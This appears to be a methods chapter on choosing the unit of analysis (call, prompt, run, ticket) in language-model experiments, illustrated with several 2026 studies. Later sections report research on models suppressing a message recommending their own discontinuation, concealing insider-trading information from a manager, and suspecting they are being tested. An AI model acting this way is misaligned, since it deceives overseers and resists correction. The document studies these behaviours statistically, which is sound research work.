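Holm correction relies on each p-value being correct. The pooled authority calls give a p-value of 10⁻¹⁰, and multiplying it by four gives 4 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is as misleading as the uncorrected value when used as evidence about tickets in general.

In the earlier example, where an edit has effects of +15 points on half of the tickets and −15 on the other half, the test on pooled calls wrongly finds an average effect in about 40% of samples. At the first Holm threshold for four tests, it still does so in about 30%. If all four feature families behaved like this independently, then even with the correction, the researcher would make at least one false claim about an average effect in about three quarters of experiments. Holm correction also does not make up for using the same authority sentence on every ticket.

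## Published studies analysed by call and by block

Some researchers have published results for the same data at two levels, or enough raw counts to calculate both. The smaller unit is a call, a decision or a simulated agent, and the larger one is the block those units share. Comparing the two shows whether the choice of unit changes a conclusion or only how certain it looks.

### Findings that lose significance by block

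In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) tested whether a fairness audit of a language model still describes the model a year later. The model read a pitch for a start-up and a profile of its founder, then decided whether to invest and how much. The pitch stayed the same, while the founder's name and university varied. Facchini made 5,400 calls to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in September 2025 and another 5,400 in September 2026, with identical prompts and the same model identifier. Each set used only 36 founder names, with 150 calls per name.

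The audit measured nine effects, such as how much more money the model gave to founders from elite universities. Facchini expressed each as Cohen's d, the difference between two mean amounts divided by the standard deviation of the amounts. The table shows the four effects whose change over the year was significant when analysed by call. The p-values are Holm-corrected across all nine effects.

| Effect | d in 2025 | d in 2026 | p-value by call | p-value by name |
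|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Elite university | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.029 | 0.585 |
| French name, compared with White American | 0.30 | 0.00 | <0.001 | 0.131 |
| University in China, compared with US | −0.24 | −0.10 | 0.006 | 0.312 |
| University in UK, compared with US | −0.14 | −0.03 | 0.049 | 0.609 |

By name, none of the nine changes is significant. These p-values come from a wild cluster bootstrap, which works as follows:

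1. Fit a regression with the tested effect fixed at zero, and keep the residuals.
2. For each name, draw +1 or −1 at random and multiply the residuals of all calls with that name by it.
3. Add these residuals to the fitted values. This creates an artificial data set in which the tested effect is zero but calls with the same name are still correlated.
4. Estimate the effect again and divide it by its standard error. Repeat this 1,999 times and count how often the result is at least as extreme as the observed one.

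As in the sign-flip test, all the calls in a block change sign together.

Facchini reports results by call and by name because the two levels have different uses. The call-level intervals "describe the audit as an auditor would perform it", while generalising to other names requires the name-level results. A claim about French names in general would rest on only six French and six White American names.

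Neither call-level nor block-level analysis captures variation between runs of the whole audit. When Facchini repeated the audit five weeks later, GPT-4.1's preference for elite universities rose only from 0.37 to 0.38, but GPT-5.6 Sol's fell from 0.34 to 0.17 and Claude Fable 5.1's rose from 0.71 to 0.88. Because some models can change this much in five weeks, a difference between one run in 2025 and one in 2026 is weak evidence of a lasting change. For GPT-4.1, the French effect changed about four times as much over the year as over the five weeks, but the effects for women and for Latinx and Kurdish names changed less than twice as much. With only one repeat per model, Facchini could not estimate the variance between runs.

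The conclusion that GPT-4.1's biases changed therefore rests mainly on a joint test of all nine effects, which has a p-value of 0.005 when clustered by name. That test uses the ordinary cluster-robust formula instead of the bootstrap, and it has 36 clusters, fewer than the common minimum of about 50. There is probably real evidence of a change, but it is weaker than 0.005 suggests.

Whether there is a preference for elite universities depends much less on the unit of analysis. The preference was positive in all 16 model runs, and in all but the two GPT-5.6 Sol runs it was positive for at least 34 of the 36 names. In one of those two runs, it was positive for only 24 names, and a sign test on the names gives a p-value of 0.065, although the call-level interval clearly excludes zero.

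#### Agents that talk to one another

In simulations with several agents, the block may be a whole conversation. Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026), in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, tested whether copies of one open model remain comparable after they talk to one another. In each run, eight agents received private briefings about a budget and discussed it in pairs for 30 rounds. Before and after the discussions, each agent answered a ten-item personality questionnaire unrelated to the budget. The outcome was how far an agent's scores moved, summed over five traits.

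In other runs, the agents had only the briefings, only the discussion, or neither. The researchers first analysed individual agents and later treated each run as one unit, because agents in the same discussion influence one another. They repeated the experiment with two budget scenarios, Greenfield and Riverton.

| Comparison | Runs | Greenfield, by agent | Greenfield, by run | Riverton, by agent | Riverton, by run |
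|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Both or briefing only | 8 and 5 | <10⁻⁷ | 0.0008 | <10⁻⁶ | 0.0039 |
| Both or discussion only | 8 and 5 | 0.004 | 0.0008 | 0.22 | 0.46 |
| Both or neither | 8 and 3 | 0.007 | 0.030 | 0.002 | 0.055 |
| Discussion only or neither | 5 and 3 | <10⁻⁵ | 0.018 | 0.080 | 0.61 |
| Briefing only or neither | 5 and 3 | 0.014 | 0.125 | 0.12 | 0.27 |

Two of the ten comparisons are significant by agent but not by run. One is between agents with only a briefing and agents with neither a briefing nor a discussion, in Greenfield. The other is between agents with both and agents with neither, in Riverton. The main comparison, between agents with both and agents with only a briefing, is significant either way. In Greenfield, all eight runs with a discussion moved further than any of the five without one. Thirteen runs can be split into groups of eight and five in 1,287 ways,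 so the p-value is 1/1,287, or about 0.0008, the lowest possible.

Analysing by a larger unit can give a smaller p-value. In the Greenfield comparison between "both" and "discussion only", the p-value is 0.004 by agent and 0.0008 by run, because the run averages varied less than expected from the differences between individual agents.

The intraclass correlations were small in the two conditions of the main comparison. The largest, 0.129, gives a design effect of 1.9 with eight agents per run, so 40 agents count as 21 independent ones.

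| Scenario | Condition | Intraclass correlation | Agents | Effective number |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Greenfield | Both | −0.079 | 64 | 64 |
| Greenfield | Briefing only | 0.129 | 40 | 21 |
| Riverton | Both | 0.034 | 64 | 52 |
| Riverton | Briefing only | 0.043 | 40 | 31 |

In both scenarios, the correlation was higher among agents that never talked. The correlations therefore do not support the claim in the paper's title that social interaction breaks independence. That claim rests on a change in the agents' average answers, which could happen even if they remained independent. But estimates from five to eight runs are too imprecise to rule out a correlation, and the run is still the right unit of analysis when agents share a discussion.

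Zheng and colleagues analyse some results by agent instead of by run. They also asked agents to predict the budgets of agents inside and outside their own discussion group. In Greenfield, predictions for the agent's own group were more accurate (p = 1.8 × 10⁻⁸, 64 agents). Those agents came from eight runs, and a one-sided sign-flip test on eight runs cannot give a p-value below 1/256, or about 0.004.

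### Findings that survive with less certainty

In *RetryBench*, Liu, Liu and Lu (2026) studied what a model does when a request to an external tool times out. Retrying might carry out the action twice, while not retrying might leave it undone. In one experiment, the prompt listed four possible actions, including a retry, in each of the 24 possible orders. For each order, the researchers made four calls on each of four tasks, two with a line saying that the evidence was weak and two without it. Without the line, GPT-5.4 chose to retry in 28 of 48 calls when the retry was listed first and in 123 of 144 when it was listed later, a difference of 27 percentage points.

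The original analysis treated calls on the same task as independent. Repeating its calculation with the published counts gives a p-value of about 7 × 10⁻⁶ for this comparison. After seeing the results, the researchers changed the unit of analysis from the call to the order. They averaged the eight calls on each order and compared the observed difference with the differences from all 134,596 ways to choose six of the 24 orders. After Holm correction over four comparisons (two models, with and without the line), the p-values ranged from 0.005 to 0.025, so the finding held in all four.

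This test assumes that the averages for the 24 orders would be interchangeable if the position of the retry made no difference, even though the positions of the other actions might matter. Its result also applies only to the four tasks tested. For GPT-5.4 without the line, the retry rate fell by 50 points on one task and 58 on another, and did not change on the other two. If the claim is about tasks in general, each task is a block, and the two zero differences do not affect a sign-flip test. The same 192 calls give three very different p-values, shown here before Holm correction.

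| Unit | Number of units | p-value |
|---|---:|---:|
| Call | 192 | 0.000007 |
| Order | 24 | 0.004 |
| Task | 4 | 0.5 |

The position of the retry almost certainly matters on some of these tasks, and the effect holds across orders. There is little evidence about other tasks.

#### Declining to test three phrasings

In another experiment, Liu and colleagues varied a misleading line in the prompt. The tool could detect a repeated request by its key, so retrying with the original key was safe. The prompt also showed a second, invalid key. When the prompt called the second key a "recovery key", GPT-5.6 Luna retried with the original key in 27 of 120 calls. With neutral descriptions, such as "another key string", the model retried with the original key in 113 of 120.

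Each of these totals combines three phrasings with 40 calls each. The researchers decline to test for a difference between the two kinds of phrasing because they chose the phrasings themselves, and such a set does not represent a wider population. An exact test would not have helped much anyway, because six phrasings can be split into two groups of three in only 20 ways, so the two-sided p-value cannot be below 0.10. A test on the 240 calls would give a tiny p-value, but the result would apply only to these six phrasings.

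The counts for each phrasing are more informative. Each of the three neutral phrasings led to safe retries in 35 to 39 of 40 calls, and each of the three "recovery key" phrasings in 5 to 16. Small changes in wording can also matter. When the prompt called the second key "unrelated", adding "not suggested for use" led to 39 safe retries out of 40, while adding "not an endorsement" led to 25.

#### When the effect is very large

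If an effect is large and consistent enough, the choice of unit of analysis may change only the precision of the estimate. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports an attempt to keep a model from becoming broadly harmful during training on narrow bad advice. Without the intervention, 27.7% of 2,100 responses to 83 distinct prompts were harmful. The 95% confidence interval runs from 21.3% to 34.6%, whereas treating the responses as independent would give about 25.8% to 29.6%. Only about 170 independent responses would be needed to give an interval as narrow as the first.

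With the intervention, none of the responses to the 83 prompts was harmful. A fall from 27.7% to zero is convincing whether the analysis counts responses or prompts, but the choice of unit has more effect on the upper limit for the true rate. If 2,100 independent responses contained no harmful ones, the researcher could rule out a true rate above about 0.14% with 95% confidence. With 83 prompts as the unit, up to about 3.6% of similar prompts could still produce a harmful response.

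### When three replicates give a p-value of 0.25

A non-significant block-level result may reflect a small number of blocks more than a weak effect. In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026), pairs of agents played a game in which each agent could either take a small reward or give up points to reveal a hidden danger to the other. GPT-5.6 Sol chose to reveal the danger in 98.9% of decisions when doing so required 0.15 points, and in 4.4% when it required 0.40 points.

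Each rate comes from three replicates of 15 games, 90 decisions in total. A test that pools the decisions gives a p-value of about 10⁻³⁶. The published means and standard deviations imply that the rate fell by at least 90 percentage points in every replicate. But a sign-flip test with the replicate as the unit gives 0.25, the smallest p-value possible with three blocks.

The same problem can arise when a researcher combines many models. Suppose 13 models each have three replicates, and the difference has the same direction in all 39 combinations of model and replicate. If the researcher reverses the signs of the 39 blocks independently, the exact p-value is 2/2³⁹, or about 4 × 10⁻¹². With 10,000 random sign patterns, the estimated p-value would be just under 0.0001. If the researcher instead reverses the signs of all 13 models together within each replicate, only three units remain, and the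 exact p-value is 0.25.

The two tests make different assumptions about dependence:

- Reversing the 39 blocks independently assumes that the results of different models in the same replicate are independent.
- Reversing whole replicates allows them to be correlated, for example because all the models played the same 15 games and those games happened to favour one choice.

The test on three units discards most of the evidence if the models share nothing within a replicate. If they share the games, the test on 39 blocks can greatly overstate the evidence, and it is better to treat each game as a block and average over the models, which gives 45 units instead of three. This does not work if the models in a replicate also share something else, such as a temporary change to the server, in which case the researcher needs more replicates.

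Using too few random draws can also limit how small a p-value can be, but this is easier to fix because more draws require no new model calls. In one part of the fairness audit, Facchini used 999 bootstrap draws and corrected for 36 tests. The smallest possible adjusted p-value was 36 × 1/1,000, or 0.036, which is the value the audit reports for two changes between DeepSeek's older and newer models. The evidence for these changes may be much stronger than that, and more draws would show whether it is.

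A study with too few runs per model can still test for an effect across models by treating each model as one unit. Zheng and colleagues tested five further models with three runs in each condition, so a test on any one model and scenario could not give a two-sided p-value below 0.10. They instead averaged the two scenarios for each model and found a positive effect in all five, which gives a one-sided p-value of 1/32, or 0.031 (two-sided, 0.063). This supports a claim about the direction of the effect across models but does not establish it for any particular model.

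### When allowing for dependence changes little

Fernandez, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CogArena*, had four models take part in ten psychology experiments through a web browser. Each model completed ten sessions of each experiment, 400 sessions in total. The researchers tested whether the data from each session showed patterns typical of people, such as cooperating after a partner has cooperated. They graded a pattern 1 if it was significant in the expected direction, 0.5 if it was in that direction but not significant, and 0 otherwise.

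These tests use the trials within one session, and an agent can see its earlier actions while it responds. It sometimes settles into repeating the same response, which makes consecutive trials correlated. The median correlation was close to zero, but it exceeded 0.3 in 23.5% of the tests of proportions, compared with 1.6% for a program that pressed keys at random. The highest was 0.93. At a correlation of ρ between consecutive trials, a common approximation for the effective number of trials is

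effective number = n(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)

For example, 100 trials with a correlation of 0.75 count as about 14.

To check whether this dependence affected the results, the researchers used a moving-block bootstrap, which resamples stretches of consecutive trials to preserve the correlations within each stretch. Repeating 920 tests this way changed 5.5% of the grades and left the ranking of the models unchanged. With longer stretches of ten trials, 12.2% of the grades changed. Qwen3-VL then moved above Gemini 3 Flash on the human-like patterns, but only among sessions with enough data. The overall ranking across all sessions stayed the same.

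The figure of 5.5% understates the effect of ignoring dependence, because the original grades already allowed for some of it. Tests of single proportions used the effective number of trials, and comparisons of paired proportions used the bootstrap. The approximation for single proportions was too strict, and replacing it with the bootstrap raised 26 grades and lowered none. An earlier version of the paired comparison ignored dependence, which typically made its p-values too small by a factor of 2.4, but correcting them changed only four grades.

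The ranking is stable because it does not depend on any single test. Each model's score is an average over 100 sessions, and the gaps are large, with overall scores of 58.6, 44.2, 36.1 and 26.4 out of 100. When Fernandez and colleagues resampled the ten repeats 2,000 times, Gemini 3 Flash ranked first in every resample.

Results for a single pattern, however, often depend on the session. Of 139 combinations of model and pattern, 60 passed the test in some sessions and failed it in others. A significant result from one session is therefore weak evidence that the model usually shows the pattern.

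### Where the choice of unit matters most

In these studies, the unit of analysis mattered most when there were few blocks, many calls per block and large differences in the effect between blocks. With many calls per block, even a tiny correlation between calls in the same block can matter. In the fairness audit, the change in the preference for elite universities has an uncorrected p-value of about 0.004 by call and 0.084 by name. A design effect of 2.8 would produce roughly this difference, and with 150 calls per name, that takes a correlation of only about 0.01. Among the agents with briefings in Greenfield, the correlation was ten times as large, but the design effect was only 1.9 because each run had eight agents.

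GPT-5.4's sensitivity to the order of actions looks strong across orders but weak across tasks, because the effect appeared in many orders but only two of the four tasks contributed to it. The intervention against harmful responses worked on every prompt tested, so dividing the data by prompt could not overturn that finding.

A small change in a p-value, such as from 0.04 to 0.06, can change the result of a significance test, whereas a ranking based on hundreds of sessions changes only if many grades move in favour of the same model. CogArena therefore gives reason to trust rankings of models with large gaps between them, but less reason to trust attribution claims, which usually depend on one or a few tests.

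These six studies are not a systematic sample of experiments on language models. They show that the choice of unit can change a conclusion, but not how often it does. The researchers had all considered dependence between observations, and most reported enough detail to compare results by call and by block. Readers cannot make this comparison when a study reports only a pooled p-value, and the error may be more common in such studies.

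## What a rejected or unrejected null hypothesis allows one to say

The results of the ticket experiment do not on their own show that a claim of seniority caused one particular escalation, that the effect will recur with next month's tickets, that customer names make no difference, or that other models behave the same way. Each of these conclusions needs its own evidence.

### From an average effect to a single decision

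A mean effect of 14.5 points across tickets does not show that authority drove the model's decisions on ticket 9, where the escalation rate fell from 20% to 15%. For a claim about that ticket alone, the right unit of analysis is the call. The 200 calls on ticket 9 give a 95% confidence interval of −15.5 to +5.5 points for its effect, so even the direction is unclear. Detecting a true fall of 5 points with 80% power would take about 900 calls per version.

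The authority sentence clearly has an effect on ticket 1, where the escalation rate rose from 40% to 80%. But it did not necessarily cause any particular escalation of the edited ticket. If each of the 100 edited calls were repeated without the sentence and with the same random draws, 40 would end in escalation instead of 80.

- At most 40 of the 80 escalations would have happened anyway, so the sentence was necessary for at least 40.
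- At most 20 of the 40 escalations without the sentence can fall among the 20 edited calls that did not escalate. At least 20 of the 80 would therefore have happened anyway, so the sentence was necessary for at most 60.

If the observed rates are exact, the probability that the sentence was necessary for a given escalation of ticket 1 is between 50% and 75%. For ticket 9, the range is 0% to 100%. More calls would measure the rates more precisely but would not narrow these ranges, because each call receives only one version of the prompt.

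A researcher who singles out ticket 1 because it has the largest of ten differences will also tend to overestimate its effect. True differences between tickets account for 218/258, or 84%, of the variance in the block differences, and chance accounts for the rest. Multiplying ticket 1's distance from the mean by 0.84 reduces its estimated effect from 40 to about 36 points.

#### Claims about one prompt at a time

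Karvonen and colleagues built a large collection of single-prompt claims with a system called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits). The model under study answers each of several thousand prompts 30 times. A second model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, looks for an unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of the responses to a prompt and writes a yes/no question to detect it. It then tries 10 to 15 edits to the prompt, and the model under study answers each edited version 30 times. A third model answers the same yes/no question about every response.

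From each investigation, the researchers take up to four claims that a particular edit changes the rate of the behaviour by at least 30 points. They label a claim true if the observed change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and discard the claims in between. The gap matters because rates estimated from 30 responses are imprecise. If an edit changed the true rate from 35% to 65%, exactly 30 points, the claim would still be labelled true about 7% of the time and false about 11% of the time.

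Three filters remove claims that would be hard to interpret:

- A language model rates how concrete the proposed cause is from 1 to 4, and claims below 3 are dropped.
- An agent carries out each edit again from a description of its intent. If the result depends on the exact wording of the first edit, it may not recur, and the claim is dropped.
- A language model that does not know the outcome flags edits that changed several things at once.

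For Gemma-3-27B, filtering and balancing reduced the number of claims from 4,433 to 1,294. The first filter and the balancing of true and false claims removed most of them. Each of the other two filters removed about a tenth of what was left.

These claims can be well supported and still apply to only one prompt. In one case, the user asked what goals streamers set on the video site Twitch but named no channel. Gemma filled in "xqc", which appeared in the prompt only as the default value for a different tool. Changing that default stopped the behaviour. This result explains Gemma's answer to that request but is little evidence of how often it copies irrelevant defaults.

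The researchers used the claims to test three tools that read a model's internal activations. Claude Opus 4.8 read a transcript and estimated the probability that a claim about it was true, with or without one of the tools. The probability that it ranked a random true claim above a random false one was 0.814 without a tool and between 0.808 and 0.812 with one. The tools' output usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but almost never a causal link between them. In a summary of the work, Karvonen and colleagues advise treating causal claims based on such tools as suggestive only, and ideally checking them with an intervention such as a prompt edit.

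The comparison of tools averages over many claims, so it needs a different block. The investigation is appropriate because claims from the same investigation share a transcript and a behaviour.

### From the tested blocks to other blocks

Suppose the ten tickets are a random draw from a list of all the tickets the company received in September. That list is the sampling frame, and the randomisation test supports conclusions about the tickets on it. Extending those conclusions to October requires assuming that October's tickets are similar. If one person or one language model wrote all ten tickets, there is no sampling frame.

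Selecting blocks by their results causes a different problem. Suppose the authority sentence has no effect and the model escalates each ticket 50% of the time. A researcher looking for tickets that the model often escalates makes 10 calls on the edited version of each of many tickets, and keeps the tickets with at least 7 escalations. About one ticket in six passes. These tickets have an average escalation rate of 74% in the calls used to select them.

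If the researcher then makes 100 calls on each unedited version, the rate will be about 50%, and the sentence will seem to have an effect of 24 points. With ten such tickets, all the differences will almost certainly be positive, so the sign-flip test will give a p-value of 0.002. This is regression to the mean, in which results selected for being extreme tend to be less extreme when measured again. The researcher can avoid it by making new calls on both versions after the selection.

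CHIVE has a mild form of this problem, because it uses the same responses to identify a behaviour and to estimate its baseline rate. If a behaviour's true rate is 25%, its observed rate will average 34% in the cases where it passes a 30% cut-off. An edit that does nothing would then seem to reduce the rate by 9 percentage points, which is well below the 50 points needed for a true claim.

#### When the researcher rewrites the scenario until the behaviour appears

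New calls do not remove the bias that arises when the researcher has selected the text itself. Suppose someone rewrites a ticket 12 times and keeps the rewrite with the highest escalation rate when the authority sentence is present. If the rewrites shift the true rates with and without the sentence independently, each with a standard deviation of 8 points, the chosen rewrite's rate will be about 13 points above average with the sentence and about average without it. Selection then adds about 13 points to the sentence's apparent effect, however many new calls the researcher makes.

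Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Propensity Inference*, when they studied what makes language models act against human wishes, which they call unsanctioned behaviour. In one of their 11 test environments, a model that selects messages for a chief executive can suppress one that recommends discontinuing the model. In their first attempts, they typically saw no unsanctioned behaviour, so they rewrote the environments until it appeared, in some cases trying about a dozen changes.

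They varied 12 factors independently of one another. Six were strategic, meaning that they affected whether unsanctioned behaviour would serve the model's goals, such as a conflict between its goals and those of the company or a threat to replace it. The other six included instructions to avoid misaligned behaviour, the date, and the amount of irrelevant material. The researchers collected 628,653 samples from 23 models and fitted a logistic regression:

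log-odds of unsanctioned behaviour = b + c₁(F₁) + … + c₁₂(F₁₂)

Here F₁ to F₁₂ are the settings of the factors, c₁ to c₁₂ are their effects, and b is a baseline for each combination of model and environment. The analysis is Bayesian, so it starts from a prior distribution for each effect and updates it with the data. It expresses effects as odds ratios, so a rise from 1% to 2% is about the same size as a rise from 33% to 50%. For the ticket experiment's average rates, the odds ratio is about 1.8.

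Strategic and non-strategic factors explained about equal shares of the behaviour. The largest effects included those of giving the model a goal, creating a goal conflict, telling it not to do what people would disapprove of, and telling it to act independently or to consult people. The relative importance of strategic factors showed no clear trend as models became more capable.

To limit the bias from rewriting, the researchers tested each rewrite on randomly chosen models and random combinations of factor settings, instead of only on the combination most likely to produce the behaviour. In the ticket example, this would mean choosing the rewrite with the highest average rate over the edited and unedited versions. The selection would then raise both rates equally, so their difference would remain unbiased.

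The protection was incomplete because the random combinations favoured settings that the researchers expected to produce the behaviour. Goal conflict, for example, was present in 75% of samples. The same 75:25 weighting would reduce the spurious 13-point effect in the ticket example only to about 8 points. The actual bias was probably smaller, since a rewrite tends to affect both versions similarly. Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge the bias and judge it minor, but they have not measured it directly. It could be measured using new environments that nobody had tuned.

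#### Eleven environments from six scenarios

The 628,653 samples also come from few blocks. The 11 environments are variations on six scenarios, and the pooled regression assumes that each factor has the same effect in all of them and lets only the baseline differ. In the ticket experiment, making this assumption reduced the standard error from 5.08 points to 2.03. The pooled intervals are therefore probably too narrow for claims about other environments. The researchers write in a footnote that a better model would count a large sample from one environment as a single data point, but would need many more environments than they could build.

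In their results, goal conflict seemed to have a larger effect on more capable models, but much of the increase came from one environment, where a user tells the model to send an email opposing a hardware purchase. Recent Claude models often asked the user for clarification first, which the researchers counted as unsanctioned behaviour even though it may have been well meant. When they excluded this environment and three others with ambiguous behaviour, the effects of goals and goal conflicts on the more capable models became much smaller. The remaining seven environments come from only three scenarios.

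Separate analyses of each model in each environment provide better evidence that goals matter. Of the significant effects from giving the model a goal or creating a goal conflict, 92% were increases in unsanctioned behaviour. But this may not hold outside artificial tests, partly because some models suspected they were being tested. Claude Opus 4.5 voiced at least a suspicion in 30% of the transcripts checked.

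### From a non-significant result to no effect

Authority has a Holm-adjusted p-value of 0.055, so the researcher cannot claim an average effect. They also cannot claim that there is none, because the interval adjusted for four tests runs from about −1 to 30 points. A true effect of 20 points would fit the data better than an effect of zero.

Even the p-value of 0.41 for customer name does not show that names make no difference. A mean block difference of 2 points with a standard error of 2.3 would give about this p-value, and the 95% interval would run from −3 to 7 points. If a 7-point difference would matter to the company, the test has not ruled out an important effect.

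To support a claim of no effect, a researcher can use an equivalence test. They choose a margin, the smallest effect that would matter, and take as the null hypothesis that the true effect is at least that large in either direction. They reject this hypothesis only if the whole confidence interval lies within the margin. They can then conclude that any average effect is too small to matter, though no experiment can show that it is exactly zero.

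Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, sets such a margin for experiments on two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. In one scenario, a trading system makes a profit from an insider tip and a manager asks whether it had non-public information. The outcome is the model's preference for the concealing answer:

q = P(conceal)/[P(conceal) + P(admit)]

Two conditions count as equivalent only if the whole 95% interval for the difference in q lies within ±0.05, or 5 points. The interval comes from resampling whole scenarios. This rule is stricter than many equivalence tests, which use a 90% interval, corresponding to a 5% risk of wrongly declaring equivalence.

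Shkolnikov used the margin to judge whether a goal and a motive for concealment had the same effect as an explicit instruction to conceal the source. They did not, as adding the instruction raised q by another 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen. This experiment was not preregistered, although its design was fixed before data collection.

The researcher has to fix the margin before seeing the results. Otherwise, someone who wanted to declare customer names harmless could choose a margin of 10 points after seeing an interval from −3 to 7. The margin should be based on the practical consequences of an effect. If the company received 1,000 tickets a month and all of them contained the edit, an effect of 5 points would mean 50 more or fewer escalations a month.

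Equivalence tests need many blocks. When effects vary as much as those of authority, the interval from ten tickets extends 11.5 points either side of the estimate, which is too wide to fit within ±5. If the true average effect were zero, the test would need about 110 tickets, with 100 calls per version, to have an 80% chance of showing equivalence at ±5. The result would still apply only to the average effect, so an edit with large but opposite effects on different tickets could pass.

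The same caution applies to a single prompt. Ku and Siddiqui calculate that if a model gives the same decision 30 times in a row, the true rate of the other decision could still be as high as 11%. It takes 157 identical decisions to bring this upper limit below 2.4%.

#### Requiring an effect to be large enough

A margin is also useful for positive claims. Ku and Siddiqui propose that auditors accept a finding about the effect of an edit only if it meets three conditions:

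1. The confidence interval from a planned paired analysis excludes zero.
2. The lower limit of the interval exceeds a threshold for practical relevance, also set in advance.
3. The researcher fixed the model, the pairing, the edit and the rule for classifying responses before seeing the results, and kept all the raw responses.

For a positive effect, meeting the second condition implies meeting the first. A finding that fails because the data do not separate the effect from ordinary variability is "inconclusive under the pre-specified protocol", which is not evidence of no effect. The table combines this rule with equivalence testing, using 5 points as both the rule's threshold and the equivalence margin. Its first three intervals are also invented.

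| 95% interval (points) | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| 7 to 22 | The effect is large enough to matter |
| 1 to 4 | There is an effect, but it is too small to matter |
| −3 to 4 | Any effect is too small to matter |
| 3 to 26 (authority, unadjusted) | Inconclusive: the effect could be negligible or large |
| −3 to 7 (customer name, unadjusted) | Inconclusive: the effect could be zero or just large enough to matter |

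Authority would therefore fail this rule even if the researcher had tested no other feature family.

The finding that activation-reading tools did not help can be read in the same way. Karvonen and colleagues varied how much the predictor could use each tool, and the score changed by between −0.012 and +0.004, with every 95% interval including zero. A small, noisy study could also produce intervals that include zero. The closeness of the estimates to zero is better evidence that the tools did not help, and the width of the intervals determines how large a benefit remains possible.

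### From one model to models in general

A result for one model may not hold for its replacement. Ku and Siddiqui compared the decisions of Llama 3.3 70B on 50 cases with those of GPT-OSS 120B, which the hosting company Groq recommends as a replacement. The decision differed in 19 cases, and the approval rate fell from 46% to 12%. They made this comparison after collecting the data, and the two models had run with different response-length limits and reasoning settings, so the change of model may not explain the whole difference. The result is still a good reason to repeat an experiment after a model change. If the old model is no longer available, nobody can test how it would have responded to a new edit, even with complete records of its decisions.

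Testing many models does not justify a claim about language models in general if researchers choose them for being well known or available. Such a panel is not a random sample, and there is no agreed population of models to sample from. The panel in Järviniemi and colleagues has nine models from OpenAI, eight from Anthropic, and three each from Google and Meta. Adding irrelevant material to the environment increased unsanctioned behaviour in Anthropic's models, reduced it in Meta's, had almost no effect in Google's and gave mixed results in OpenAI's. The average effect over the 23 models would therefore depend heavily on how many came from each company, and adding more Meta models could reverse its sign.

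Shkolnikov reports results for the two models separately and never pools them. When the manager did not already know about the insider tip, the preference for concealment was 33 points higher for Gemma and 13 points higher for Qwen, so an average of 23 points would describe neither model. The effect also varied with the phrasing of the question. For Gemma it was 59 points with positive phrasing and 8 with negative phrasing, and for Qwen it was 25 and 1.

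A researcher can say that an effect appeared in both models tested, or in 20 of 23, without assuming anything about sampling. To say that language models in general behave this way, the researcher must argue that the untested models are similar, for example because they share training data or methods.

### Rewriting an overstated claim

A report on the ticket experiment might state:

> Claims of authority drive the model's escalation decisions (n = 2,000, p < 0.001).

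The sample size counts calls instead of tickets, and the p-value depends on that error. "Drive" suggests that authority determines individual decisions, although the escalation rate fell on two tickets. The claim also attributes the whole effect to authority, when an irrelevant sentence raised the rate too, and leaves out the three other feature families tested. A version that the data support is longer:

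We tested one version of the model on ten tickets drawn at random from those received in September, with 100 calls for each version of each ticket. Adding a sentence that the sender holds a senior position raised the escalation rate by an average of 14.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3 to 26, not adjusted for multiple tests). The rate rose on eight tickets and fell on two. A paired randomisation test with the ticket as the unit gave p = 0.027, or 0.055 after Holm correction across four feature families. This is not sufficient evidence of an average effect on September's tickets. Adding an irrelevant sentence raised the rate by 5 points. The difference between the two effects was 9.5 points (p = 0.10, or 0.20 after correction).

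A one-sentence summary could read, "A statement of seniority raised escalation on eight of ten tickets, but we could not establish that it does so on average across tickets, or that it has a larger effect than an irrelevant sentence."
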